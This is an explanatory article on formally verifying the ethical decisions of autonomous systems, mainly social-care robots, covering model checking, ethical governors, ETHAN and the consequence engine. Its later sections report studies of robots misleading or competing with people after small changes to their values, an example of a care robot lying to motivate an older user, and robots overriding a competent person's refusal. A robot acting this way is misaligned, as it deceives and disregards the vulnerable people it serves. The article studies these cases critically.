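# Formal verification of ethical behaviour in autonomous systems and the trustworthiness of social-care robots

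## What is to be proved, and about which robots

Formal verification uses logic and exhaustive computation to prove that a system, or a mathematical model of it, meets a written requirement. Engineers first applied it to hardware and conventional software. Over roughly the past fifteen years, researchers have also applied it to machines that make ethically significant decisions, including social-care robots. These robots give older or disabled people practical help, reminders, monitoring or company at home or in a care home. A proof can settle part of the question of whether people can safely rely on such a robot, but the rest needs other kinds of evidence.

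In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give a rule drawn from work on ALMI, a prototype home-assistance robot. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, for example by saying no when the robot asks whether to call, it must not call during those four minutes. This exception protects the user's autonomy.

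Verification checks whether the robot obeys that rule, while validation checks whether people want the rule in the first place. Here the rule falls short, because a person who has fainted cannot assent to anything. On a literal reading the exception then applies, and a robot that follows the rule perfectly makes no call when one matters most. Calinescu and colleagues used a logical checking tool to compare the rules with the robot's purpose, and found this rule over-restrictive.

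To close this hole, the robot must be able to tell a refusal from silence, but what its cameras and microphones pick up can be misleading. The user may be looking for a dropped pill, or may have said "no" to someone on the telephone. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged emergency robot that treats sensor readings as evidence for assessing risk and never as confirmation of an emergency. The robot asks the user for a response before a timed escalation, and further evidence during the wait can bring the deadline forward. Silence therefore leads towards a call, whereas under the literal ALMI rule it prevents one.

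Analysing the software alone cannot show whether people rely on the robot to the right degree, because that depends on the people as well as the machine. The user may refuse help because she assumes the robot will check on her again in ten minutes, when nobody has programmed it to. Her son may stop telephoning in the evenings because the robot is there. The user may also find the robot a nuisance and unplug it.

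### The robots

Social-care robots vary widely in what they can do and how they can cause harm. Mobile helpers, such as the TIAGo robot on which ALMI runs, have wheels and an arm and can fetch things. Reminder and companion devices mostly talk; the best known is ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop machine. Robotic pets offer comfort, and physical aids lift, move, dress or wash people. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) describes an example of each: Paro, a robotic baby seal that senses touch and sound, and RIBA, which uses human-like arms to move patients between a bed and a wheelchair. If RIBA makes a mistake, it could drop someone, while a reminder device's mistake may be less obvious, such as a missed tablet or a private remark passed on to a relative.

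The closest thing many older adults have to a caregiving robot, apart from a robot vacuum cleaner, is a speaker with a voice assistant, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). The couple live in New Hampshire with a wheeled Stretch 4 robot, which a university laboratory is piloting. It leads the husband, who has dementia, through exercises and reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and one that tripped could injure a person with limited mobility. Some US states subsidise companion robots through public health programmes, as Sweatman (2026) reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*. In October 2026, UTMB (2026), the medical branch of the University of Texas, was recruiting older people to use ElliQ, a companion robot, for reminders and wellness check-ins.

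Two articles in Chinese state media describe machines in use in care homes. *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026) describes a home in Wuzhen where a service robot brings meals and a mobile shower system lets one carer bathe a bedridden resident, a job that used to take two. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) reports that humanoids lead tai chi at a Shenzhen nursing home. Both articles draw on places that have adopted them, which is weak evidence of how well the machines work elsewhere.

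What a rule has to achieve depends on where the robot works. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) points out that care homes usually have staff on site and a set procedure for raising an alarm. A private home may go long stretches between visits and has almost no technical support. An unnecessary alert in a care home sends a nurse down the corridor, but a missed alert in a private home may leave someone who has fallen on the floor for hours.

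### Ethics in the design, or in the reasoning

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by their relation to ethics. An ethical impact agent merely has ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles and works out what they require in the situation at hand, including when they conflict. A full ethical agent, the prime example being a normal adult human, also has features such as consciousness and free will. Moor thought robot ethics should aim at explicit agents and leave full agents to speculation.

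On this scheme, a robot that executes the four-minute rule is an implicit agent, because people did the moral thinking when they wrote the exception and the robot looks up the result. A robot would be an explicit agent if it represented "protect the user from harm" and "respect the user's wishes" as separate principles and used them to rank calling against not calling each time. The boundary is a matter of degree, but it affects what there is to prove. For the implicit robot, one can try to prove that its behaviour never includes calling against a refusal within four minutes. For the explicit robot, one can also try to prove that its reasoning procedure always picks the option its principles rank as least bad.

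The case for explicit agents is that designers cannot foresee every situation in a cluttered home. Dennis and Fisher (2024) accept this in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* and conclude that, since these systems are not full moral agents, the developer or deployer is responsible for their reasoning and needs some way to verify it. Moor added a limit that verification does not address. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose somebody's next meal, and that person could still justifiably prefer to choose it. The same applies to a competent person on the floor who does not want an ambulance.

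A machine can acquire ethical principles in two ways. In a top-down system, people choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and programmers encode it. A bottom-up system learns from examples or rewards. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learns from pairs of actions in particular dilemmas, with the more ethical action in each pair marked. Integers record how far each action involves harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, and the program infers a general preference rule from this data.

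Top-down systems are easier to verify because decades of work on proving properties of symbolic programs apply to them. The same is true of systems that learn explicit rules people can read. Where a system learns only a statistical model, Dennis and Fisher thought in 2024 that formal verification might not yet be possible, with testing as the fallback. For such models, the process that Calinescu and colleagues set out in 2026 incorporates the rules into the training data and adds guardrails that operate while the agent runs.

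### How a model checker works

The two main ways to prove that a system has a property are deductive verification and model checking. In deductive verification, one describes the system as a logical formula ψ, writes the requirement as a formula φ, and derives "ψ implies φ". In model checking, one builds a finite model M of everything the system can do, and a program checks every possible execution of M against φ. If none violates φ, the requirement holds in the model, written M ⊨ φ.

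The requirements are usually written in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. "Always p" means that p holds at every step of an execution, and "eventually p" means that p holds at some step. "Next p" means that p holds one step later. "P until q" means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

A toy care robot with four states is enough to see the method at work:

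- **Charging.** When the battery is full, the robot moves to Watching.
- **Watching.** If it detects a person on the floor, it moves to Asking. If the battery runs low, it moves to Charging.
- **Asking.** If the person says yes, or does not answer within a minute, it moves to Calling. If the person says no, it moves back to Watching. If the battery runs low, it moves to Charging.
- **Calling.** When somebody answers, it moves to Watching.

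The designer wants the robot never to abandon a person after asking the question. In temporal logic, this requirement is always (Asking → next (Calling or Watching)). The model checker starts at Charging, follows every arrow, and checks which states can come after Asking. It returns the counterexample Charging, Watching, Asking, Charging, in which the robot asks someone on the floor whether they need help and then drives off to its dock. The designer caused this unintentionally by applying the low-battery rule, which is sensible in almost every state, to Asking as well.

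If the designer deletes that one arrow, the property holds in every execution of the model, because even an endless run only revisits the same four states. Testing could never give that assurance. But the proof covers only the model, which has no state for a flat battery, so a real robot could still lose power halfway through its question without contradicting the proof.

Adding such events can make the model much larger, because every independent yes-or-no fact (is the door open, has the user taken her tablets, is a visitor present) can double the number of states. With twenty such facts the toy robot has about four million states, and with forty it has more than four trillion. Computer scientists call this the state explosion problem. Distances, speeds and joint angles are even harder to include, because they vary continuously and have no finite list of values. Better algorithms and faster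 computers make larger models feasible, but somebody still has to decide what to leave out.

### Agents and governors

One answer is to formally verify only the part of the robot that makes the important choices. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) proposed dividing an autonomous system into layers and checking each differently: real-world tests for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control software, and formal verification for the decision-maker on top. Instead of exact sensor values, the decision-maker usually needs only a yes-or-no signal from the layer below showing whether a threshold has been crossed.

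They wrote the decision-maker as a BDI agent, a program that stores explicit beliefs, desires and intentions and uses them to choose plans. Here a belief is a stored piece of information, possibly false; a desire is a long-term goal; and an intention is a goal the program is now pursuing. In their example, an agent that has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food adopts a plan to go to the shop, buy food, go home and eat. A care robot with the goal of keeping the user safe might have a plan to call emergency support if it believes that she is on the floor and has agreed to a call. Because the program contains the reasons for each choice, a model checker can examine them. The tool that Fisher and his co-authors built runs the agent program through all its possible executions, so nobody has to build a separate model of it by hand. Dennis and Fisher were still using the same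 framework in 2024.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster set out to prove only that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Whether the option really is safe depends on the world, and no model of the world is exact. If a user has fallen and the robot wrongly believes that they are sitting on the floor to play with a grandchild, it doesn't call for help, and the proof still holds. The researchers regard proving only this as a strength because it separates a robot that took a known risk from one that had bad information, much as we judge people by whether they did their competent best. The distinction is fair, and useful to anyone looking for the fault afterwards, but both failures feel the same to the person on the floor. A narrower proof therefore leaves the user's safety more dependent on the robot's perception.

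The ethical governor also separates the ethics from the rest of the decision-making. Charisi and colleagues credit the concept to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who developed it with colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology for armed military robots. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the motors or weapons that would carry it out. It allows a lethal action only if the action breaks no prohibition and some obligation requires it. Otherwise, it blocks the action and reports which constraint failed. Later researchers adapted the idea for robots that protect people. One version, the consequence engine, simulates each available action first. In the kitchen example, the planner might propose a call and the governor might block it because the user has refused. A governor is attractive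 to verify because it is small and can be checked separately from the rest of the robot, provided that every action passes through it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

One common definition of trust is a person's willingness to rely on others and be exposed to their actions or decisions. *TICK*, a paper on software for trust between humans and robots, takes this definition from Mayer and colleagues. Exposure matters because somebody with nothing to lose has no need of trust. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the robot. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines it as what makes an agent a well-placed target for trust, such as its capacities, reliability and safety. Overtrust is relying on a robot more than its abilities justify and undertrust is relying on it less, and neither can be determined from the robot's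 specifications.

People can also trust a robot for different things. Performance-based trust concerns whether it can do a task reliably and unsupervised, such as noticing that someone has fallen. Relation-based, or relational, trust means accepting the robot as a social agent, for example trusting it to respect a refusal and keep what it saw private. Gul and colleagues use this distinction in their review, and it matters in care because a robot may win one kind of trust without deserving the other. A device that chats pleasantly every morning could easily persuade its owner that it would also notice a fall, even if it has no means of detecting one.

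### Which evidence answers which question

Proofs about decision procedures, care schedules and rule sets can establish that a robot's program, or a model of it, follows its rules. Proofs about moral theories and rule sets can also help in finding the right rules by exposing a contradiction or an unwanted consequence, but only the people who will live with the robot can say what they want from it. Runtime enforcement applies the rules to the running machine by monitoring it and intervening before it breaks one. Tests show how well the machine perceives real rooms and people, but only in the situations tested.

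Evidence about reliance has to come from people. Controlled experiments can change one thing about a robot, such as whether it makes a mistake, and measure whether participants keep following its guidance. Field studies, interviews and surveys show what older people and their carers do with a robot, or say they would do. The evidence on older users is limited. The studies from 2013 to 2024 that Gul and colleagues reviewed were mostly laboratory work that relied on questionnaires and interviews. Many of them recruited healthy older adults without age-related disabilities, who are not the people most likely to need a robot to call for help.

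Standards set out what a manufacturer should have to show before a robot enters someone's home. Accident investigators work back from a harm to find whether the rule, the program, the sensors or somebody's misplaced confidence was at fault, and they need records to do this. The designers of the four-legged emergency robot keep records that link each response to the observations and commands that produced it.

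## Proofs that a robot follows its ethical ranking

When Arkin's governor blocks an action, the weapon does nothing, but an aircraft running out of fuel has no such safe default. It has to come down somewhere, and every place within reach may put something at risk. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes ETHAN, an agent program built for such cases. ETHAN ranks its principles and uses the ranking to pick the least bad plan. Its designers set out to prove that it always does so.

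The proofs were meant to support certification. A regulator who licenses a human pilot assumes that the pilot will break the Rules of the Air if necessary to save a life. Nobody can assume this of software, so its developers need evidence that it breaks rules when it should and only then. Care robots raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A robot that must stay out of the bathroom unless invited should presumably go in if it hears someone collapse there.

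### ETHAN and the emergency landing

An ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or let it become false. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks them all by how grave it is to violate them, with ties allowed. Dennis and Fisher restated these definitions in 2024 with an example policy for an unmanned aircraft, which has four principles: do not harm people (f1), do not harm animals (f2), do not damage yourself (f3) and do not damage property (f4). They write the order as f4 > f3 > f2 > f1, from the least grave violation to the gravest, so damaging property is the mildest violation and harming people is the worst.

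A principle such as "do not harm people" is too abstract to check a plan against. Moving ten metres to the left, for example, may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. ETHAN therefore ranks concrete concerns, such as "do not collide with people", separately for each phase of the flight.

ETHAN compares two plans by counting the concerns each would violate, starting with the gravest rank. The plan that violates fewer concerns of that rank is more ethical. If the plans tie, the comparison moves down a rank, and plans that tie at every rank count as equally ethical. One grave violation therefore outweighs any number of milder ones. In one of the 2013 test scenarios, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The agent turns left, which would damage the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right would damage the aircraft and might hit a member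 of staff. Carrying straight on would violate only one concern, but that concern, a collision with a manned aircraft, is the gravest.

In the emergency landing, the aircraft may have up to four sites to choose from:

| Landing site | Principle violated | When the agent should land there |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Whenever it is available |
| Empty public road | f4 (property) | Only if there is no empty field |
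| Field with overhead power lines | f4 (property) | Only if there is no empty field |
| Field with people in it | f1 (people) | Only if there is nowhere else |

Landing on the road and landing among the power lines tie, because this policy has only one category for property. The 2013 version of the scenario has finer ranks: people (5), critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the rule against flying below 500 feet (2) and the aircraft itself (1). Landing on the road violates ranks 4 and 2, while landing among the power lines violates ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both plans violate rank 4, but only the power-line landing violates rank 3, so the road is the better choice under this ranking.

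*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts this approach with the more common one of sorting choices into ethical and unethical, which doesn't help when every choice is unethical. With a ranking, one can still prove that the agent picks a plan that violates a principle only if no other available plan is ethically better.

### Checking the program itself

The proof uses AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), the program model checker that Fisher and his co-authors built for BDI agents. AJPF executes the agent on a modified version of the software that runs Java programs. Whenever the agent takes in information from outside, AJPF supplies one possible set of facts and lets the program continue. When the run ends or reaches a state it has already examined, AJPF returns to the last point where it supplied facts and tries a different set, until it has tried them all. Users write requirements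 in temporal logic with an added operator B, meaning "the agent believes".

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) explain in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that AJPF has the advantage of checking the same code that the agent will later run. The check happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down. However, program model checking needs more computing power than ordinary model checking and can handle fewer possibilities.

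In the 2023 talk *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis lists three ways the team varied the facts for the aircraft. First, they gave the agent anonymous plans with every combination of violated concerns. Second, they fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. With four landing sites, there are fifteen combinations with at least one site open. Third, they fixed the plans but varied whether each one worked.

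The 2013 paper reports a check of this last kind. Another aircraft is approaching head-on, and the Rules of the Air require a right turn, which fails because the intruder follows. A planner then offers three alternatives: turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule; return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft; or make an emergency landing, which risks that and more. AJPF explored every order in which these plans could succeed or fail, with the intruder free to appear or vanish at any moment. One of the properties it proved is

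always (B concern(φ4) → B others_violate(φ4)),

where φ4 is the rule against colliding with aircraft. In words, if the agent believes that its current plan risks such a collision, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried does too. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states. To make it possible, the researchers had to store extra beliefs in the agent for AJPF to inspect. They disliked doing so, since anything added to a program can affect how it runs, and they left open how well the method would scale.

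The least-bad property can hold even when the ranking is bad. If a designer mistakenly ranked property above people, the agent would land in the crowd to spare the road, and the proof would still succeed. A check on the specific scenario, that the aircraft never lands among people while the road is free, would fail and expose the mistake. Dennis and Fisher therefore treat the scenario checks as closer to validation, and the least-bad property as verification proper. A care robot would need both, and residents and carers could help to write the scenarios.

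According to the journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), the agent chooses the most ethical available plan only "to the best of its beliefs". ETHAN gets the list of concerns each plan violates from the planner, and in the prototype the researchers wrote a stand-in planner by hand for each scenario. The agent also records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. A plan that might bruise one person would therefore tie with one that might kill ten, because both would violate "do not collide with people".

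Its designers also assumed that the agent is in only one context at a time, with one policy. If two contexts overlap, one policy may rank φ2 as graver than φ1 and the other may rank φ3 as graver than φ1, but nothing determines how φ2 compares with φ3. Contexts in a home overlap all day, unlike the distinct phases of a flight. For example, a visitor may be in the room when the user's tablet is due, and the robot then needs a way to rank the reminder against the user's privacy.

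### The consequence engine

ETHAN relies on a planner to work out what each plan would violate. A consequence engine instead works this out by simulating each action before the robot takes it. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts with a person walking towards a hole in the ground and a nearby robot with four possible moves. The engine scores the outcome of each move for both the person and the robot, giving 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

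| Robot's move | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move with the lowest score for the person. Here it goes ahead right and causes a minor collision, which ordinary safety software would try to avoid.

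The researchers tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One had the engine, and others stood in for people. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and the stand-ins could not detect it. A tracking system supplied each robot's position, and a laptop ran the simulations. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. To choose among so many moves, the team replaced the simple rule with a weighted score that combined progress towards the robot's goal with danger to the others.

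With one "human", the robot succeeded in every run by getting in the way of the robot playing the "human", whose collision avoidance then turned it aside. The researchers then added a second "human", the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. In the other 14 runs it rescued neither, although it had time to save one. Winfield (2014), in a blog post that shares the paper's title, blames dithering. The robot set off towards one "human", detected the danger to the other, turned round and reached neither in time. The team had chosen not to give it a rule for such dilemmas, partly because they thought that ethicists, not engineers, should write one. The rescues it did make were due to noise, because small differences in starting position and timing meant that the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot was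 already on its way to that "human" when it detected the other danger.

In the 14 failures, the robot may have picked a move every half-second that was as good as any other, and still saved nobody. A proof that each choice is the least bad one available would not rule out such failures. Ruling them out would take a requirement about whole sequences of actions, for instance that a robot carries through any feasible rescue it has begun. Dennis's 2023 talk still lists reasoning over sequences of actions among the open questions.

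### Verifying the engine

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that AJPF could check it. In place of the weighted score they used a filter, which works as follows:

1. Simulate every available action and list the outcomes for the humans and for the robot.
2. Add up the severity of the outcomes for the humans under each action, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
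3. Do the same for the robot, using only the actions that remain.
4. From whatever is left, take the action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

Let A be the set of remaining actions and s(a) the total severity of action a for the party under consideration. The filter keeps each a in A for which s(a) ≤ s(a′) for every a′ in A. In the table above, the filter for the human leaves only "ahead right", so the robot's own score doesn't affect the choice.

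With a weighted score, a large benefit to the robot can outweigh a small harm to a person unless somebody chooses the weights carefully. The filter makes that impossible, but it also rules out some sensible trades, such as letting the robot come slightly too close to a person to save itself from destruction. The filter also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. The researchers thought this too simple for many situations, and singled out robots in the home, where privacy conflicts with the need to report a problem.

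To keep the number of states finite, the team replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step, and at each step each of two "humans" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Using AJPF, the team proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human who needed help. They did prove that a human does not fall in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

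Even this result depends partly on the layout of the grid. If both humans were in danger and the robot had a clear path to each, it would have to abandon one of them, and the property would fail. That never happened on this grid because the hole blocked the robot's path to one of them whenever both were in danger.

The team then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates exact probabilities. The first human never falls in, and the second falls in with probability 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. These results apply only to this grid, and they differ sharply from those of the e-pucks, which saved nobody in 14 of 33 runs. The grid robot always starts by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and the hole then cuts it off from the second human. It crosses the grid in a single step, so it cannot turn back partway. The grid's humans advance on the toss of a coin,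 while the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole and tiny variations at the start decided who survived.

The researchers obtained a stronger result by removing the grid. They gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. This gives 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 65,536 combinations across all four actions. AJPF explored every combination and proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. The engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative also does so or harms a human. The proof does not depend on assumptions about distances, speeds or people's behaviour. Because it covers every possible simulator output, it shows that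 the engine follows its priorities but not that the outputs are correct.

### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

The engine that AJPF checked in 2015 had never controlled a physical robot, and the e-pucks' Python program was hard to translate into a form AJPF could read. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues addressed both problems in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They wrote the ethical decision-maker for a NAO humanoid robot as a BDI agent in Python, and built a translator that automatically converts the decision-maker for AJPF. AJPF still checks a translation rather than the code the robot runs, so they recommended building a program model checker for Python itself.

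They also gave the NAO a separate planner, because a governor that can only veto options cannot start a rescue that the robot's ordinary software would not propose. The e-puck team had avoided this problem by simulating every point on a small grid, which is impractical in a larger space. If every task the NAO's ordinary software suggests would leave the human too close to danger, the planner proposes three places to intercept the human: the earliest point on their predicted path that the robot can reach in time, and two further along. This method suits one scenario, and its designers accepted that it would not generalise.

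The researchers used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story, as the code of ethics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The researchers knew the laws' shortcomings and wanted only a familiar set of rules to test. The robot compares two tasks first by which keeps the human further from danger, then by which better carries out an order, then by which keeps the robot itself safer. It ignores differences between tasks that both meet a preset threshold. The thresholds therefore determine part of the robot's ethics, since a generous safety margin for the robot makes it more protective of itself.

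The paper presents five demonstrations, each a single run that the researchers call representative. A second NAO played the human. Without orders, the robot avoided a dangerous object even though its goal was there, but it walked to the object when ordered to. When the "human" headed for danger, the robot intercepted it, even when ordered to go elsewhere. In these rescues, the robot evaluated five options, two of which kept the "human" far enough from danger, and chose the one that was safer for itself. The simulator's estimates of walking times were wrong, so the robot arrived from the side instead of head-on. The rescue still worked because the ethical layer re-evaluates the options about once a second. The "human" was walking at only two centimetres a second, which left plenty of time for re-evaluation.

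For the proof, the researchers left out the robot and the simulator and gave the decision-maker every possible set of preferences between two tasks. Under each law, either task could be better, or neither. They proved one property for each law. The robot never selects a task if another would keep the human safer. It selects a task that carries out an order less well only if the alternative is worse for the human. It selects a task that is more dangerous for itself only if the alternative is worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

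With two tasks, each proof covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute, but with three, the researchers gave up after a week. They had also found a counterexample to the requirement that the robot always eventually chooses a task. The possible preferences include circular ones, in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No task is then the best, so the robot selects none. The researchers argued informally that comparisons based on real distances cannot be circular, and excluded such cases. The three-task proofs then succeeded, but each covered about 1.7 million states and took between 64 and 76 hours.

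Adding one task had multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, so the five options of the actual rescue were far too many to check exhaustively. The researchers considered three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but the robot compares those with the tasks it already had. A pairwise comparison that works for three tasks seems unlikely to fail for five. A deductive proof could probably cover any number of tasks at once, but exhaustive search is limited by computing capacity.

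The choice of Asimov's laws as the test code also shows that a successful proof may do little for the person concerned. Under these laws, the competent person on the floor who does not want an ambulance gets one anyway if the robot predicts harm, because the first law outranks the second. The robot would be following its verified ranking, and the person would be justifiably angry. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one way of checking the choices themselves, which Anderson and colleagues call an ethical Turing test. An ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's, although in care the resident may disagree with the ethicist.

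### When the predictions are wrong

These proofs arguably leave out the hard part, which is predicting what people will do. In the NAO's simulator, a human walks in a straight line to an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops half a metre from the robot. Someone who steps round the robot will reach the danger even though the robot has followed its ranking.

Bremner and colleagues argued, much as Fisher, Dennis and Webster had in 2013, that one can prove only that a robot acts for the right reasons. Because the decision-maker is separate from the simulator, engineers can also test the simulator on its own and improve it without invalidating the proof. But the evidence for the simulators in these experiments comes from small robots in nearly empty arenas.

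Simulation may be unable to predict some consequences. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that simulating movement can reveal an impending collision but not a threat to someone's free will. Simulation is also unlikely to capture the privacy risks when information passes among a few relatives and health workers. Their example is a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot might check that the owner knows the risks, and should then let them smoke in peace. To do that, it has to find out what the owner knows and wants, which it cannot learn by calculating trajectories.

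Dennis and Fisher proposed an arbiter that receives evidence from several specialised reasoners, such as ones for safety, privacy, and dignity or politeness, and weighs their findings by explicit rules. Developers could verify the arbiter with the methods described here and assess each reasoner by whatever method suits it. The design divides the problem into parts, but Dennis and Fisher were clear that it solves none of them. Getting a machine to recognise an affront to someone's dignity, and testing whether it has done so, remains much harder than ranking the affront once the machine has found it.

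### Turning the ethics around

Winfield, who led the e-puck experiment, later became a sharp critic of the idea behind it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) argue that anyone who builds an ethical robot has also done most of the work of building an unethical one. To protect people's interests, a robot must predict what they will do and represent what is good for them, and it could use the same abilities to exploit them. In laboratory demonstrations, a minor change to how the robot valued outcomes made a helpful assistant compete with the "human" or mislead it.

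Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, about users or technicians who change the settings accidentally or deliberately, and above all about hackers. Standards and the fear of exposure may restrain manufacturers, and fixed settings would stop users from tampering. Encryption could protect the rules, or the robot could check them against a secure server and operate without explicit ethics if the check failed. But they doubt that any of these measures would stop a determined attacker, and they conclude that the risk casts serious doubt on whether it is wise to put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

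A proof like the one above does not protect against tampering, because it covers one version of the program and no longer applies once somebody changes it. However, people can read an explicit ranking and check it again. Dennis and Fisher suggested in 2024 that a robot which adapts to its user's values could keep re-verifying itself against standard scenarios and flag any preference that conflicts with them. The same routine should catch a crude reversal of the robot's priorities, unless the attacker also disables the routine.

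Leaving out the ethical layer would not remove the danger either, because a care robot needs to predict its user's movements to avoid bumping into her and will probably know her habits. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that putting a robot's behaviour under the control of a few rules makes it much easier to attack. This also makes the robot easier to inspect, and their demonstrations do not show which effect is larger.

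Fixed settings are also a particular problem in care. If neither the user nor her carers can adjust the robot's priorities, she cannot choose to risk another fall rather than have it watch her in the bath. A better compromise might let her change some priorities within limits verified in advance, but somebody would then have to check every ranking she could choose.

### Work since 2025

Several newer projects try to relax ETHAN's assumption that the agent knows for certain which principles a plan will violate. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) deals with planning when outcomes are uncertain. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* applies fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, to decisions that depend on ethical risk. That could help distinguish the bruise from the ten deaths, which ETHAN treats alike.

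*Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith on ETHAN's other restriction, its limitation to a single context. They combine formal verification with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and allow for changing surroundings and several agents. Their case study, like ETHAN's, is an unmanned aircraft. *Formal Raising* takes ETHAN's ranked plans as a precedent but applies ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, which it calls raising. The order of priorities is configurable, and when principles conflict, the system gives both a resolution and an explanation.

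## Proofs about moral theories, and what they revealed

ETHAN's designers wrote a short ranking of principles for one kind of aircraft. Moral philosophers have proposed theories meant to cover any choice, and some of these include factors missing from ETHAN's ranking, such as what the agent intends and whether a harm is a means to its goal or only a side effect. Several groups have expressed such theories in logic so that a computer can apply them. A machine can apply a theory correctly and still give an unacceptable answer, just as it can with a bad ranking. This happened with a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire.

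### Describing a moral choice to a computer

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library called HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents). The user first describes a situation as a "causal agency model". In one example, an elderly-care robot has to get an unmotivated Mr Smith to exercise. The robot could falsely tell him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails.

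| Part of the model | Mr Smith's case |
|---|---|
| Actions | Lie, or refrain from lying |
| Consequences | False belief, motivation, exercise, health |
| Mechanisms | The lie produces the false belief, which produces motivation, then exercise, then health |
| Utilities | False belief −1, good health +5, poor health −5 |
| Intentions | By lying, the robot intends Mr Smith to be healthy |

A mechanism states exactly when a consequence occurs. No consequence may depend on itself, even indirectly, so once the robot picks an action, the program can work out all the consequences. Later versions of HERA add background facts, such as whether it is dark.

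HERA uses a "but-for" test to decide what caused what. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program sets the first event to false, leaves the other mechanisms unchanged and recalculates. If Mr Smith had no false belief, he would not be motivated, would not exercise and would not be healthy, so the false belief is a cause of his health.

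HERA expresses each moral principle as a formula and checks whether the formula holds in the model. The utilitarian principle permits an action only if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying to Mr Smith has a utility of 4 and not lying has a utility of −5, so under this principle the robot should lie. The Pareto principle rules out an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health but worse for the truth of his beliefs, so this principle permits both options.

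The principle of double effect forbids the lie. It comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. In HERA, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad.

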